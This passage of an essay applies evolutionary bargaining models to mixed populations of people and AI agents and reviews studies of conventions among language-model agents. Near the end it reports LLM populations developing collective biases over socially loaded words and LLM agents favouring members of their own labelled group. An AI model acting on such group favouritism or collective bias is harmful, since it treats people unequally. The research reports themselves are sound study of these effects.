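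Even without that option, majority members often failed to take advantage of partners who conceded. In session 2, the minority demanded Low 90% of the time, so demanding 6 would have earned a majority member 5.4 on average. Yet majority members demanded only 4 in 44% of their encounters. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that some disliked earning more than their partner or preferred the safe choice. Another possible reason is that majority members had only about 33 rounds to learn and often had little to gain by demanding more. Minorities demanded Low 69% of the time on average, and against a partner who does so, demanding 6 earns just 0.14 more than demanding 4. A longer experiment might therefore have produced a larger gap.

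No replication of the experiment appears to have been published, although bargaining studies that don't mention the Red King effect may bear on the same question. Gallo's experiment with networks of buyers is related, but it tested the effect of how much information each side has, not the effect of group size.

### The map/territory objection

A larger and more decisive experiment would still leave open whether the effect explains any inequality outside the laboratory. Modellers have proposed it as a way to understand how sexist and racist discrimination arises in academic collaborations. In *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, Feiten (2023) considers the three main defences of such models: that they are structurally similar to the world, that evidence confirms them, and that they provide how-possibly explanations, which show one way a phenomenon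 could come about. Feiten argues that none of these strongly supports this kind of modelling "in its present form". The journal *Philosophy of Science* accepted the paper.

In the models, as in real workplaces, members of a small group deal with outsiders more often than members of a large group do. But in a review of O'Connor's 2019 book *The Origins of Unfairness*, Watkins and Smead point out that who benefits from this difference also depends on the payoffs and on how people learn. To explain a real case, O'Connor would have to show that the people involved were playing the right kind of game.

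O'Connor answers that risk aversion, wariness of outsiders and inherited norms are common, and that all of them make minority disadvantage more likely. Including them makes the models more realistic but weakens their most striking claim, that a minority can lose out through size and learning alone. Wariness of outsiders is a form of bias, and an inherited norm may come from past discrimination, so a model that needs them to produce the disadvantage no longer supports that claim.

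The experiment by Mohseni and colleagues is the main empirical evidence. Rubin and Šešelja, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, discuss how far simple models can guide policy. Rubin, who helped to run the experiment, defends such models, and Šešelja cites it as an example of checking a model's results against data. Šešelja does not think it is enough for a result to appear in many different models, because they may all share an unrealistic assumption that nobody has varied. She would also like modellers to include known facts about the case they are studying, for example by using publication data to set the numbers in a model of a scientific community. The bargaining experiment does not do this for academic collaborations. It supports the claim that group size can affect what people demand, but provides little evidence of how much group size affects actual credit or pay.

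Watkins and Smead accept the effect as a fascinating how-possibly explanation, but they think O'Connor oversells it by presenting it as a plausible account of many real cases. Under apartheid, for example, a powerful minority oppressed the majority, which is easier to explain by power or historical precedent than by how fast each side learned. When modellers add differences in power or starting position, those differences usually decide the outcome regardless of group size.

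That objection is persuasive for large historical injustices, but weaker for new settings where neither side has much power over the other and no custom exists yet. Fewer other factors compete with the effect of group size in those settings, although one would still need to know the payoffs.

### What is enough to produce inequality

Modellers do not appear to have published a direct reply to Feiten, but they have defended their approach elsewhere. O'Connor (2017), in *Modeling Minimal Conditions for Inequity*, argues that a model can be useful without representing the real causes of inequality. It may be meant to show that a few commonplace factors are enough to produce inequality. On this view, a poor fit with the world can even strengthen the argument, because if unequal conventions arise in a model without prejudice, removing prejudice from a real society may not be enough to end them.

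This is a good answer to the complaint that the models leave out racism or sexism. It is a weaker answer to Feiten, because "enough" can mean enough in the model or enough among people. Equations or simulations can establish the first without data. The second also depends on whether people learn and bargain roughly as the model's agents do, so supporting it requires an appeal to similarity or to experiments.

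The support needed also depends on which claim about inequality is meant. In a 2025 lecture, O'Connor says unfair conventions between groups require social categories, behaviour that depends on those categories, and learning. None of these refers to group size, and in Bruner's simulations unequal conventions also arose between groups of equal size. Watkins and Smead's point about payoffs barely weakens the claim that unequal conventions can arise this way. It is a much stronger objection to the claim that the smaller group will usually lose, which requires payoffs in a certain range and is the only one of the two claims that the experiment tested.

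Rubin defends models as counterexamples. A model can show that bad outcomes don't always come from bad individuals. She says that how seriously to take a counterexample depends on how plausible and robust the model is, but that its agents only need to behave as real people seem to. This is a lower standard than explaining an actual case, and the bargaining models arguably meet it, because people learn from experience and members of small groups meet outsiders more often than members of large groups do.

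According to Rubin, models can also help identify policies that may backfire. Suppose that research teams lack diversity partly because people leave collaborations in which they get less than their share. Grants for diverse teams would then encourage these people to enter or stay in such collaborations, which could increase inequality and, in the long run, reduce diversity. A funding body could respond to this risk by collecting data on how teams divide credit, without believing that the model explains the present lack of diversity.

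The modellers do not always stay within these limits. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that inequitable bargaining emerges "with high probability" under conditions found everywhere. They use this against the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that any distribution of goods is just if it came about through just acquisitions and transfers. If voluntary bargains tend to leave whole groups with less, they argue, one cannot accept Nozick's view and also hold that race and gender should not be important in deciding who gets what. This conflict exists even if such outcomes are merely possible. But the claim that they are probable is about real societies, and a model alone cannot support it. The 14 sessions, which had no labels or fair option, add only a little evidence.

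A more promising approach is to use the model for one part of an explanation and other evidence for the rest. Bright, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) do this in *On the Stability of Racial Capitalism*. They start from historians' evidence that capitalism and racial hierarchy spread together, and use bargaining models to explain why the combination lasted. Race is easy to see, hard to change and passed on to children, which makes it an effective label for keeping an unequal convention in place. Bright and colleagues appeal to historical accident and power to explain which group gained the advantage, much as Watkins and Smead recommend.

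## What the models predict when one group consists of AI agents

Bargaining between people and AI agents is new and has few customs, so group size could matter. Applying the models requires knowing how common the agents are, how fast they learn compared with people, and how unequal the possible splits are. This section applies models built for human groups and species, and does not report findings about AI agents.

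### The responsiveness ratio

Let a be the share of AI agents in a population that meets at random. A person then has a fraction a of their encounters with agents, and an agent has a fraction 1 − a of its encounters with people. Let s and h be the learning speeds of agents and people, meaning how quickly each group would change its behaviour for a given gain if it met only the other group. In the game with two demands, let x be the share of agents that demand Low and y the share of people who do. The replicator equations are then

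dx/dt = s(1 − a) × x(1 − x)(L − Hy)

dy/dt = ha × y(1 − y)(L − Hx)

These have the same form as the equations for a fast and a slow group. The agents' responsiveness relative to people's is

R = s(1 − a) / (ha)

If R is above 1, the agents adapt to people faster than people adapt to them. The two sides adapt to each other equally fast when s/h = a/(1 − a), or equivalently when a = s/(s + h). Agents that learn three times as fast as people therefore adapt to the other side faster until they make up 75% of the population. If they learn a third as fast, this holds only until they make up 25%.

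In the machinery market, every buyer is an agent and every seller is a person, so nobody trades with their own group. The ratio is the same if both sides learn deal by deal, because each member of the smaller group then takes part in (1 − a)/a times as many deals as each member of the larger group.

What counts as one agent is less obvious. A program that holds a thousand negotiations at once, with a separate record for each, is best treated as a thousand agents. If it keeps one shared record for all of them, it is closer to a single agent that gains experience a thousand times as fast.

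### From rare agents to common ones

The table shows how often the agents would get the High demand if agents and people learned equally fast and every starting mixture were equally likely. It also shows how fast the agents would have to learn for the two sides to be equally responsive.

| Agents' share | R at equal learning speeds | s/h at which R = 1 | Starts from which agents get 6 in the 4/6 game | Starts from which agents get 9 in the 1/9 game |
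|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 1/9 | 39% | 77% |
| 25% | 3 | 1/3 | 44% | 66% |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 3 | 56% | 34% |
| 90% | 1/9 | 9 | 61% | 23% |

When agents make up a tenth of the population, they are nine times as responsive as people. In the 4/6 game they tend to concede, and people get 6 from 61% of starting points. When agents make up nine tenths, people are the more responsive group and tend to concede instead. In the 1/9 game, the advantage shifts to the minority because the threshold for demanding High is below one half. When agents are the minority in this game, they get 9 from 77% of starting points.

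The assumption that every starting mixture is equally likely is doubtful for agents that are copies of one model. Suppose that agents make up 10% of the population, the split is 4/6 and half of the people start by demanding Low. The agents then get 6 only if fewer than 20% of them start by demanding Low. A varied group is unlikely to meet that condition, but copies of a model that opens with 6 in nine deals out of ten would meet it, so a shared opening habit can outweigh a ninefold difference in responsiveness.

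An agent with a fixed policy doesn't learn, so s and R are both zero and it is the slow side at any value of a. Only the people adapt, and what they learn depends on the policy. They learn to demand 4 if the agents always demand 6, and to demand 6 if the agents always demand 4. In the second case, the agents never take advantage of anyone.

A group that learns slowly would eventually raise its demands in response to people's concessions, but a group with fixed demands can't. If half of the agents always demand 6 units and half always demand 4, people do best by demanding 4 from every agent. The agents then receive 5 units on average, and half of the deals leave 2 units unclaimed.

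An agent that holds out for 6 also gets less at first than it would by demanding 4. If only half of the people demand 4 at the start, it averages 3 instead of the safe 4. Under the replicator equation, it has made up this loss by the time 81% of people demand 4. But people take nine times as long to reach that share when agents are 10% of the population as when they are 90%, because they meet agents less often.

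### What sets an agent's learning speed

A deployed language model's weights, or parameters, usually stay fixed until its developer releases a new version. With the same weights, the same instructions and no record of earlier deals, an agent makes the same mix of demands every time. But this fixed policy can include concessions that sellers learn to exploit. If an agent opens with 6 and drops to 4 whenever a seller refuses twice, sellers who discover this will refuse twice, and the tactic will keep working while the weights stay fixed.

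Within a single conversation or game, a model can learn from the record in its prompt. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs with exploitable patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 reached a near-optimal win rate sooner than people, although people eventually won about as often. The weaker GPT OSS 120B won less as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long record.

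Groups of language models have appeared to learn more slowly than groups of people. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups played five coordination games in a row. When feedback included the direction to move in, human groups needed on average 0.9 fewer rounds with each new game. For the language models, the average change ranged from 0.4 fewer rounds to 0.3 more, and none of these trends was clearly different from zero. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that people adapted to their partners more consistently than individual language models did. So s can be above or below h, depending on the model and the task. Models newer than those Wang and colleagues tested may well learn faster within a game.

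Such learning affects a convention between groups only if it carries over to the next partner. An agent that doesn't remember past sales can adapt to one stubborn seller and still make its usual opening demand to the next. Stored memory can carry lessons forward, but not always reliably. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) had people and agents play three board games repeatedly, with the agents using several methods of learning from earlier games. People shifted fairly steadily from tempting, short-sighted moves to better ones, whereas the agents' gains were often noisy and short-lived.

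If many AI agents share one memory, this could reduce the share they get while a convention is forming but help them keep whatever share they end up with. During formation, pooled experience lets them adapt sooner, which in the 4/6 game tends to make them concede. Once a convention exists, the same pool gives each agent a larger sample of past deals, which in Young's model makes them less likely to give way after a run of unusual demands.

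Developers can also retrain a model on data from all its users. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described a system that uses people's interactions with its model to train a new version as often as every five hours. That model writes code, but a bargaining agent trained this way could adapt to thousands of sellers within a day.

The effect of group size then depends on how the agents are trained. If training rewards the average result over all deals, deals with people still count in proportion to their frequency, and the factor 1 − a remains. If the developer trains a separate policy for dealing with people, that factor disappears, and the agents can adapt quickly even when they seldom meet a person.

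The mix of agents in use can change even without retraining. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that the strength of selection in evolutionary models can represent how quickly users adopt or discard agents, or how quickly developers replace them. If users drop agents that get only 4, the group's behaviour can change even though no single agent learns anything.

Operators can change s through instructions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had mixed groups work towards a shared description of an abstract shape. In groups where a third of the members were agents, the researchers told the agents either to keep more of their own wording or to adopt more of their partners'. A measure of how far the agents shaped the ideas in the final description, relative to its wording, rose from 0.60 to 1.30 with the first instruction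 and fell to 0.34 with the second. The first instruction also reduced agreement by about a tenth. Describing a shape isn't bargaining, but an operator could as easily tell a buying agent never to go below 6. Such an agent would also risk more failed deals.

If the AI agents are all copies of one model and all demand 6, none of them provides evidence that demanding 4 would have yielded more. The group then keeps demanding 6 until the developer changes the model, when all the copies may switch at once. Between releases, the agents adapt more slowly than people, however capable the model is, but over a longer period they may adapt faster if releases come more often than people revise their habits.

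### Update frequency and who leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, reached a parallel result for algorithms that classify people. A bank, for example, may use credit scores to decide on loans, and applicants may open extra credit cards to raise their scores. Earlier researchers treated this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. They always made the bank the leader because they assumed that applicants adapted at once to whatever rule it chose.

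Zrnic and colleagues let both sides learn over time and showed that the side that updates less often leads. If an email provider keeps the same spam filter for months, spammers have time to write messages that get past it. The provider therefore leads, and should choose a filter that still works well after spammers adapt. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, the spammers lead. They then care how their messages will fare against the filter that the provider trains in response.

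Ride-hailing drivers have sometimes exploited an algorithm that adjusts fares quickly. They went offline together, waited for the platform to raise fares because drivers seemed scarce, and then came back to collect the higher fares.

Under certain conditions, if the gap in update frequency is large enough, the slower side does as well as it could by moving first and foreseeing the response. In classification, both sides can prefer that users move first. In one of the paper's examples, a company predicts an outcome from users' features, and users can shift those features by up to 2 units to raise their predicted score. If the company moves first, users shift by the full 2 units, which gains them 0.4 on average and adds 0.4 to the company's prediction loss. If users move first, they shift by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the retrained model put less weight on the features.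 Their average gain rises to 0.5, and the company's added loss falls to 0.25.

In the demand game, the two sides no longer share that preference. Each would rather lead, because the leader takes the larger share and the follower gets the rest. An operator that controls its agents' update schedule therefore has a reason to slow it down.

The models also differ in foresight. In Zrnic and colleagues' model, the slow side learns to choose the action that draws the response that benefits it most from the fast side, while members of a slow group in the Red King models only react to current payoffs. This difference hardly matters in the 4/6 game, where slowness tends to help either way, but it can decide the outcome in the 1/9 game. There, a slow group that reacts to current payoffs usually ends up with 1, whereas an operator who foresees that people will eventually accept 1 can keep demanding 9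 and get it.

A company that plans ahead and sets one policy for all its agents is closer to a leader than to a crowd of learners. The Red Queen effect should favour people when agents are common and the split is very unequal, but it offers them little protection against such a company. People could also lead if they acted together, as the drivers did, though this would be much harder for sellers who have never met.

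### Who receives an agent's share

A human seller who concedes ends up with less money. An AI agent's share goes to its user, its operator or nobody, which affects both who is disadvantaged and how the agent learns.

If households send agents to bargain for them, the households receive the agents' share. When these agents are rare and tend to concede, people who delegate get less than people who bargain for themselves. Some will then stop using agents, which lowers a and makes the remaining agents even more responsive. If agents do better than people, more people will use them, which raises a and makes the agents less responsive. In the 4/6 game, both changes reinforce the emerging advantage, at least until a convention has formed.

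If a firm's agents bargain on its behalf, their many small gains all go to one owner. Suppose one firm runs 90 agents in a population with ten people. Agents get 6 out of 10 when they deal with people, and all other deals are equal splits. A person then averages 4.1 instead of 5, and an agent averages 5.1. Each agent gains only 0.1 on average, but the firm collects that gain from all 90.

Sometimes nobody receives an agent's share, as when an agent in an experiment plays for points that no one can spend. A convention that favours the agents then leaves people with less and benefits no one. People who take 6 when bargaining with such agents leave no one worse off, unless the agents themselves have interests.

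The models also assume that a group learns from the payoffs it bargains over, but an AI agent may learn from something else. Suppose an operator earns a fixed fee per completed deal and trains its agents to complete as many as possible. Since demanding 4 always leads to a deal, the agents will drift towards 4 regardless of how common they are or how fast they adapt, and their users will receive only 4. Applying the responsiveness ratio therefore requires knowing what the training rewards.

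### What could change the terms

Changing how fast agents learn could shift the odds, but not by much. When agents are 10% of the population and the split is 4/6, slowing their learning to a ninth of people's speed raises their chance of getting 6 from 39% to 50%. Slowing it much further raises that chance to at most 67%. If both sides slow down by the same factor, the odds stay the same and failed deals go on for longer.

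A regulator who wanted to protect people in a market full of AI agents would also need to know how unequal the split was likely to be, because faster updating by agents would help people in the 4/6 game and hurt them in the 1/9 game. In either game, the faster updating would have to come before the convention settled to have this effect.

Hiding the labels would go further. In the Nautilus interview *Minority Groups Lose When They Collaborate with Power*, O'Connor says that this kind of inequity would not arise if people stopped recognising each other as members of different groups, but that this is perhaps hopeless to wish for. Labels are easier to hide for AI agents, which can bargain by text under any name. When agents are rare, even occasional mistakes about who is an agent would make it unprofitable to demand 6 from them. But people would no longer know when they were dealing with a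 machine, and many would want to know for other reasons. Hiding labels also does not guarantee fairness, because a population without labels can still end up in the wasteful mixture of 4s and 6s.

O'Connor's favoured remedy is an explicit social rule about who gets what. For AI agents, the rule could be to always demand 5. People who can recognise these agents do best by demanding 5 from them, however common the agents are. If people can't tell the agents from other people, the rule can also change how people treat each other. In the 4/5/6 game under the replicator dynamics, the wasteful mixture can't persist once agents that always demand 5 make up more than two in fifteen of the population (about 13%). Fewer than one in five partners then demand 6, so people do better by demanding 5 than 4, and everybody ends up at the equal split.

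*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models AI agents that follow fixed rules in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a share and both players get nothing if the receiver rejects it. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who imitate more successful members of their own group. Proposers offer either 10% or 50%, and receivers either accept both offers or reject the lower one. AI agents that always rejected the lower offer made fairness the norm, because proposers earned nothing from low offers to them. When people nearly always copied whoever was earning more, this took about 58 such agents.

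AI proposers that always offered half had no effect under those conditions, however many there were. Receivers got half from them whether or not they were willing to accept less, so they had no reason to become stricter. About eight AI proposers were enough if they offered half only to receivers who would reject anything less, but this strategy requires the agents to know in advance what each receiver will accept. When the researchers varied the size of the offers and how strongly people responded to payoffs, it produced near-complete fairness in about half of the combinations, compared with about 88% for mixtures of agents with unconditional rules.

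In the demand game, an agent that always demands 5 works like the strict receiver, because a partner who demands 6 from it gets nothing. Such a rule is hard to keep up voluntarily, because an operator whose agents could get 6 gives up a sixth of their income from each deal by holding them to 5.

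## How language-model agents form conventions among themselves

An operator can give its agents a fixed rule, such as always demanding 5. Without one, the agents have to reach a convention by adapting to each other. Most experiments on how they do this use the naming game, in which randomly paired players each pick a name and earn a reward if the names match. People who play it in the laboratory come to share a name without anyone directing them.

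### The naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the game with populations of 24 agents, all copies of one language model. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. At each step, a program drew two agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and otherwise both lost 50.

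The prompt describes a game between Player 1 and Player 2, who each want as many points as possible, and asks the model what Player 1 should choose. It contains the rules, the ten letters in a new random order, and a record of the agent's last five encounters, with both players' choices and the points earned. It does not mention the population or that the partner changes.

Matching on any letter earns the same number of points, so an agent's best choice is the letter its partner is most likely to pick. At first, it has no basis for predicting that choice. If both agents choose at random among ten letters, they match one time in ten and lose an average of 35 points each.

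In the early encounters, most pairs failed to match and several letters were about equally popular, but then one letter took over. All populations except those of Llama 2, the oldest model, had settled on a shared letter by round 15. Populations of 200 agents also reached consensus in about as many rounds, though a round contains more encounters in a larger population. Agents choosing among 26 letters reached consensus too. The rules rewarded agents only for matching their current partner, not for agreement across the population.

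### How unbiased agents produce a biased population

Since all letters are equally good, each should win equally often. But when agents could use the whole alphabet, nearly all of them chose A first, and their populations always settled on it. Testing a single agent is enough to reveal this individual bias. With the ten-letter list, which left out A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no clear preference in their first choices, yet their populations still settled on some letters more often than others. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, because it goes beyond what the members' individual preferences would suggest.

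To trace its origin, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent without memories picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is consistent with having no preference between the two letters.

Suppose that one agent picks Q and its partner picks M. Both lose 50 points, and each will probably switch letters next time. The first agent picks M with a probability of 95%, and the second picks Q with a probability of over 99%. Now suppose that both switch, meet new partners and fail to match again. Each agent has then used both letters once and seen both letters once, so their records differ only in order, but the first now picks M 55% of the time and the second 85% of the time. The table gives the probability of picking M for each of the eight most common records after two encounters.

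| First encounter (own letter, partner's letter) | Second encounter | Chance of picking M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q, M | M, Q | 55% |
| M, Q | Q, M | 85% |
| Q, Q | Q, M | 94% |
| M, M | M, Q | 16% |
| Q, M | M, M | 100% |
| M, Q | Q, Q | 0.4% |
| M, M | M, M | 99.9% |
| Q, Q | Q, Q | 1% |

Each pair of neighbouring rows shows one history and its mirror image, with Q and M swapped. If the agent treated the letters alike, its chances of picking M in the two rows would add up to 100%. For agents that have failed twice, they add up to 140%. These agents follow their latest partner 85% of the time if that partner used M, but only 45% if the partner used Q. Averaged over all eight records, the chance of picking M is 56%, and agents that have failed twice account for nearly four fifths of the excess over 50%.

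Once slightly more agents pick M, those who pick it succeed more often, and because agents nearly always repeat a success, M spreads until everybody uses it. In the memory model of Axtell and colleagues, an agent that has seen each letter once would have no reason to prefer either. The Llama agent does prefer one in this case, although a test of its first choice does not reveal it. Similarly, a developer might find that a bargaining agent opens with 4 and 6 equally often and still not know which it prefers after two failed deals.

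### Why the size of the population matters

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, largely the same team (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) then studied how collective bias depends on the number of agents. Asking a model for every choice is too slow for thousands of agents. But with two words to choose from and a memory of five encounters, an agent can have only 1,365 different records, counting the shorter ones at the start. The team therefore measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each record and ran the simulations from a table of the results. In the paper's 2025 preprint, they compared such a table with the model's actual answers for 64 shorter records and found significant differences in four, about as many as expected by chance.

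They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Interaction changed the agents' initial preferences in three ways:

- It could amplify a preference. Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their populations chose it even more reliably.
- It could create one. Agents with no initial preference between "White" and "African" formed populations that favoured "African".
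- It could reverse one. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of 24 settled on "gay".

The standard mathematical model of the naming game, in which each agent has a fixed bias, produces only the first of these. The direction also depended on the language model. When the choice was between "her" and "his", the four models' agents started with nearly identical preferences, but QwQ and Phi-4 populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

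Larger populations were more predictable. The table shows how often GPT-4o populations that reached consensus settled on "African" rather than "White".

| Number of agents | Settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 60% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", to around 10,000, for QwQ choosing between "Black" and "White". NERDS, one of the researchers' groups at the IT University of Copenhagen, says in its summary of the work that populations of the same model can reach opposite outcomes only because one is bigger. The clearest example is Llama's choice between "straight" and "gay", which reverses only with six or more agents. More often, a larger population makes the word that was already ahead more certain to win.

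In Bruner's bargaining model, the relative size of the two groups mattered. The naming game has only one group, and its total size determines how strongly luck in the early pairings affects the outcome.

### Which basin the agents start in

To explain why large populations are predictable, Flint and colleagues wrote down an equation for a population so large that luck plays no part. Let xₖ be the share of agents whose memory contains record k. Then

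dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

where Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that an agent with record i has record k after meeting an agent with record j. The first term is negative because every encounter changes an agent's record, so agents with record k lose it. The second term adds up all the meetings that leave an agent with record k.

Once all agents remember only the same word, the consensus lasts if they always repeat that word and nothing disturbs it. The consensus is stable if a few agents who start using the other word return to the common one, and unstable if their word spreads. Flint and colleagues calculated the stability of each consensus for every model and word pair. In Llama populations, a consensus on "White" is unstable and a consensus on "African" is stable, so a large population can settle only on "African". In GPT-4o populations, both are stable, and each has its own basin of attraction,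 the set of starting states that lead to it.

All agents begin with empty memories, so a very large population always starts from the same point. With GPT-4o, a population that starts there tends to converge on "African". In a population of three, a few chance matches on "White" can lead the agents to converge on "White" instead, which happened in 40% of the runs that reached consensus. With a thousand agents, these chance matches average out.

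Because the agents' starting point is fixed, a convention with a large basin may never occur if they start outside it. The size of a basin therefore doesn't measure how likely a convention is here, unlike in most of the bargaining models.

Some populations never agree. For Llama's choice between "less" and "more", neither consensus is stable, and large populations go on using both words.

### Do the models just recognise the game?

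Language models' training data includes a great deal of game theory. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may therefore be reproducing published results instead of organising themselves. They gave 14 models the naming-game prompt, ten times each, and asked what theory it resembled, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge, but many predicted this too.

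Barrie and Törnberg also object that the code makes agents cut their word list to the last word that matched, which would make agreement trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend this rule as a standard part of the naming game. The 2026 simulations provide a better answer, because consensus still emerges when an agent's memory only adds the latest encounter and drops the oldest.

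The reply answers the main objection by pointing out that the models misunderstand their situation. When the researchers asked several models whether they were playing against one opponent or a population, every answer was one opponent. A player with one permanent partner should stick to the first word that works. But if everyone in a population did so, different pairs would stick to different words, and the population would never agree.

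How agents respond to failure matters just as much. Suppose that agents always repeat a word after a success and always switch to their partner's word after a failure. When a Q agent meets an M agent, they swap words, so the number of agents using each word stays the same. A population that always followed this rule would never reach consensus. The Llama agents do reach consensus because they depart from the rule when they have longer records to draw on.

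A model also cannot learn from the literature which word to choose, since all the words are equally good. Yet populations have favourites, which differ between models and can be the opposite of what single agents prefer. Flint Ashery and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned an established word for a stronger one without outside pressure, whereas a model following the textbook would have kept the word that worked.

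Leakage is thus a plausible explanation of why agents repeat a success, but it does not explain well which convention wins. A memorised result is of little use to researchers who want language models to stand in for people, though Ashery and colleagues say that they do not use the models this way. Whether agents' habits come from game theory papers or elsewhere matters less for predicting how the agents will behave in a market, as long as they keep those habits outside the experiment. Research can affect people too. Barrie and Törnberg cite a finding that economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

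Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations. Barrie and Törnberg would be more convinced by a game that is completely new to the model, or by an experiment with full control over the training data. They doubt that replacing the words with odd symbols would be enough, because the game's structure would still be recognizable. They see some promise in looking inside the model for signs that it recognizes the game, or in measuring how well it predicts the text of the prompt. Researchers can also give agents a history that conflicts with the published result and observe which one the agents follow.

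### Networks and memory

Real agents are seldom equally likely to meet every other agent. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks where each could meet only three neighbours. Some networks connected all the agents by short paths, while others grouped them into clusters with few links between them. The agents chose among ten letters and remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Each of the 432 runs lasted 1,600 encounters.

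| Network | Encounters remembered | Matches at the end | Encounters until the number of letters settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Short paths | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Clusters | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Clusters | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

On networks with short paths, a long memory slowed the agents down because they could still see outdated choices. On clustered networks with a long memory, the number of letters in use settled quickly, but usually at more than one, because each cluster agreed on its own letter and kept it. The agents that connected clusters did worst, since their neighbours in different clusters used different letters. A high rate of successful encounters therefore does not show that all the agents share a convention.

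Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under fictitious play, an agent makes its best response to the choices of the partners it remembers. Under reinforcement learning, it repeats whichever choice has brought the best payoffs. Fictitious play predicted the agents' choices better at every memory length. When the researchers gave 240 of the same records to Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini, they chose the same as Gemini about 95% of the time.

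This matters for bargaining because O'Connor found minority disadvantage in a memory model whose agents choose in essentially the same way. But the evidence has two gaps. The researchers counted any letter tied for best as a correct prediction, so their accuracy measure gives little evidence of how the model breaks ties, where much of Llama's bias arose. The naming game also has no safe option like a demand of 4, so it can't show whether agents weigh a certain gain against a risky one as a best responder would.

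The form of an agent's memory matters as well as its length. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two GPT-5.4 mini agents invent a code for eight objects. Over the final 50 rounds, agents that saw only their 20 most recent rounds understood each other 66% of the time. Agents that also kept a private list of rules did so 53% of the time, apparently because old and conflicting entries piled up. This is weak evidence, with three runs of each kind, but it suggests that adding memory does not always help an agent learn a convention.

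In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the stored choices of the four models from the group-size study to simulate networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. For three of the models, consensus took longer when agents had fewer neighbours. In the slowest case, agents with four neighbours took 12 times as long as agents that could meet anyone. With 16 neighbours, QwQ populations never took more than 1.8 times as long. Part of the delay came from groups of neighbours that had agreed on a word the rest of the population was abandoning.

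Fixed neighbours could also make consensus possible. Large populations of Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old" when any agent could meet any other, but they always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. They again failed to agree when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter.

The network rarely changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached consensus, the same word won most runs on every network. Both exceptions were in GPT-4o populations. With 100,000 agents, "she" always beat "he" when any two agents could meet, but "he" always won when each agent had four neighbours.

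In some networks, a few agents were hubs, with many more neighbours than the rest. The best-connected agents had about 12.6 times as many encounters as the least connected, but typically reached a given success rate only about 1.5 times sooner. An agent can learn quickly and still fail to coordinate if its partners have not yet settled on a word. A minority in the demand game does not have to wait for its partners to settle, because it can demand 4.

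Hubs also affect how many stubborn agents, which always use the other word, it takes to overturn a convention. On the network with the largest hubs, the median share needed was 3% if they occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest neighbours. For most of the models, conventions were harder to overturn in populations where any agent could meet any other than on networks with randomly placed stubborn agents. Safety tests that ignore the network may therefore make a convention look more secure than it is.

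### From names to shares

In a naming game, both partners always earn the same amount, and every name is worth the same. These experiments can therefore show which convention wins, but no group gains or loses from the result. They would not reveal a Red King effect even if a fast-adapting group played a slow-adapting one. With two names, an agent does best to use whichever name more than half of its partners use, and at a threshold of exactly one half, a difference in speed gives neither group an advantage.

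In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and the agents involved kept a record of who gave what to whom. Chen then tested each agent with further divisions, varying the labels and the record. Chen ran the experiment on fifteen OpenAI models and repeated the main tests on three Claude models.

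Chen measures favouritism as the points an agent gives its own group's member minus the points it gives the other group's member. When agents could not keep any points themselves, the label alone often produced a difference of 6 to 9 points. When they could keep points, the label's effect fell to about 2 points and the record of past rounds mattered more, adding about 3.5 to 8 points on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. Agents also extended this favouritism to newcomers, based only on their label.

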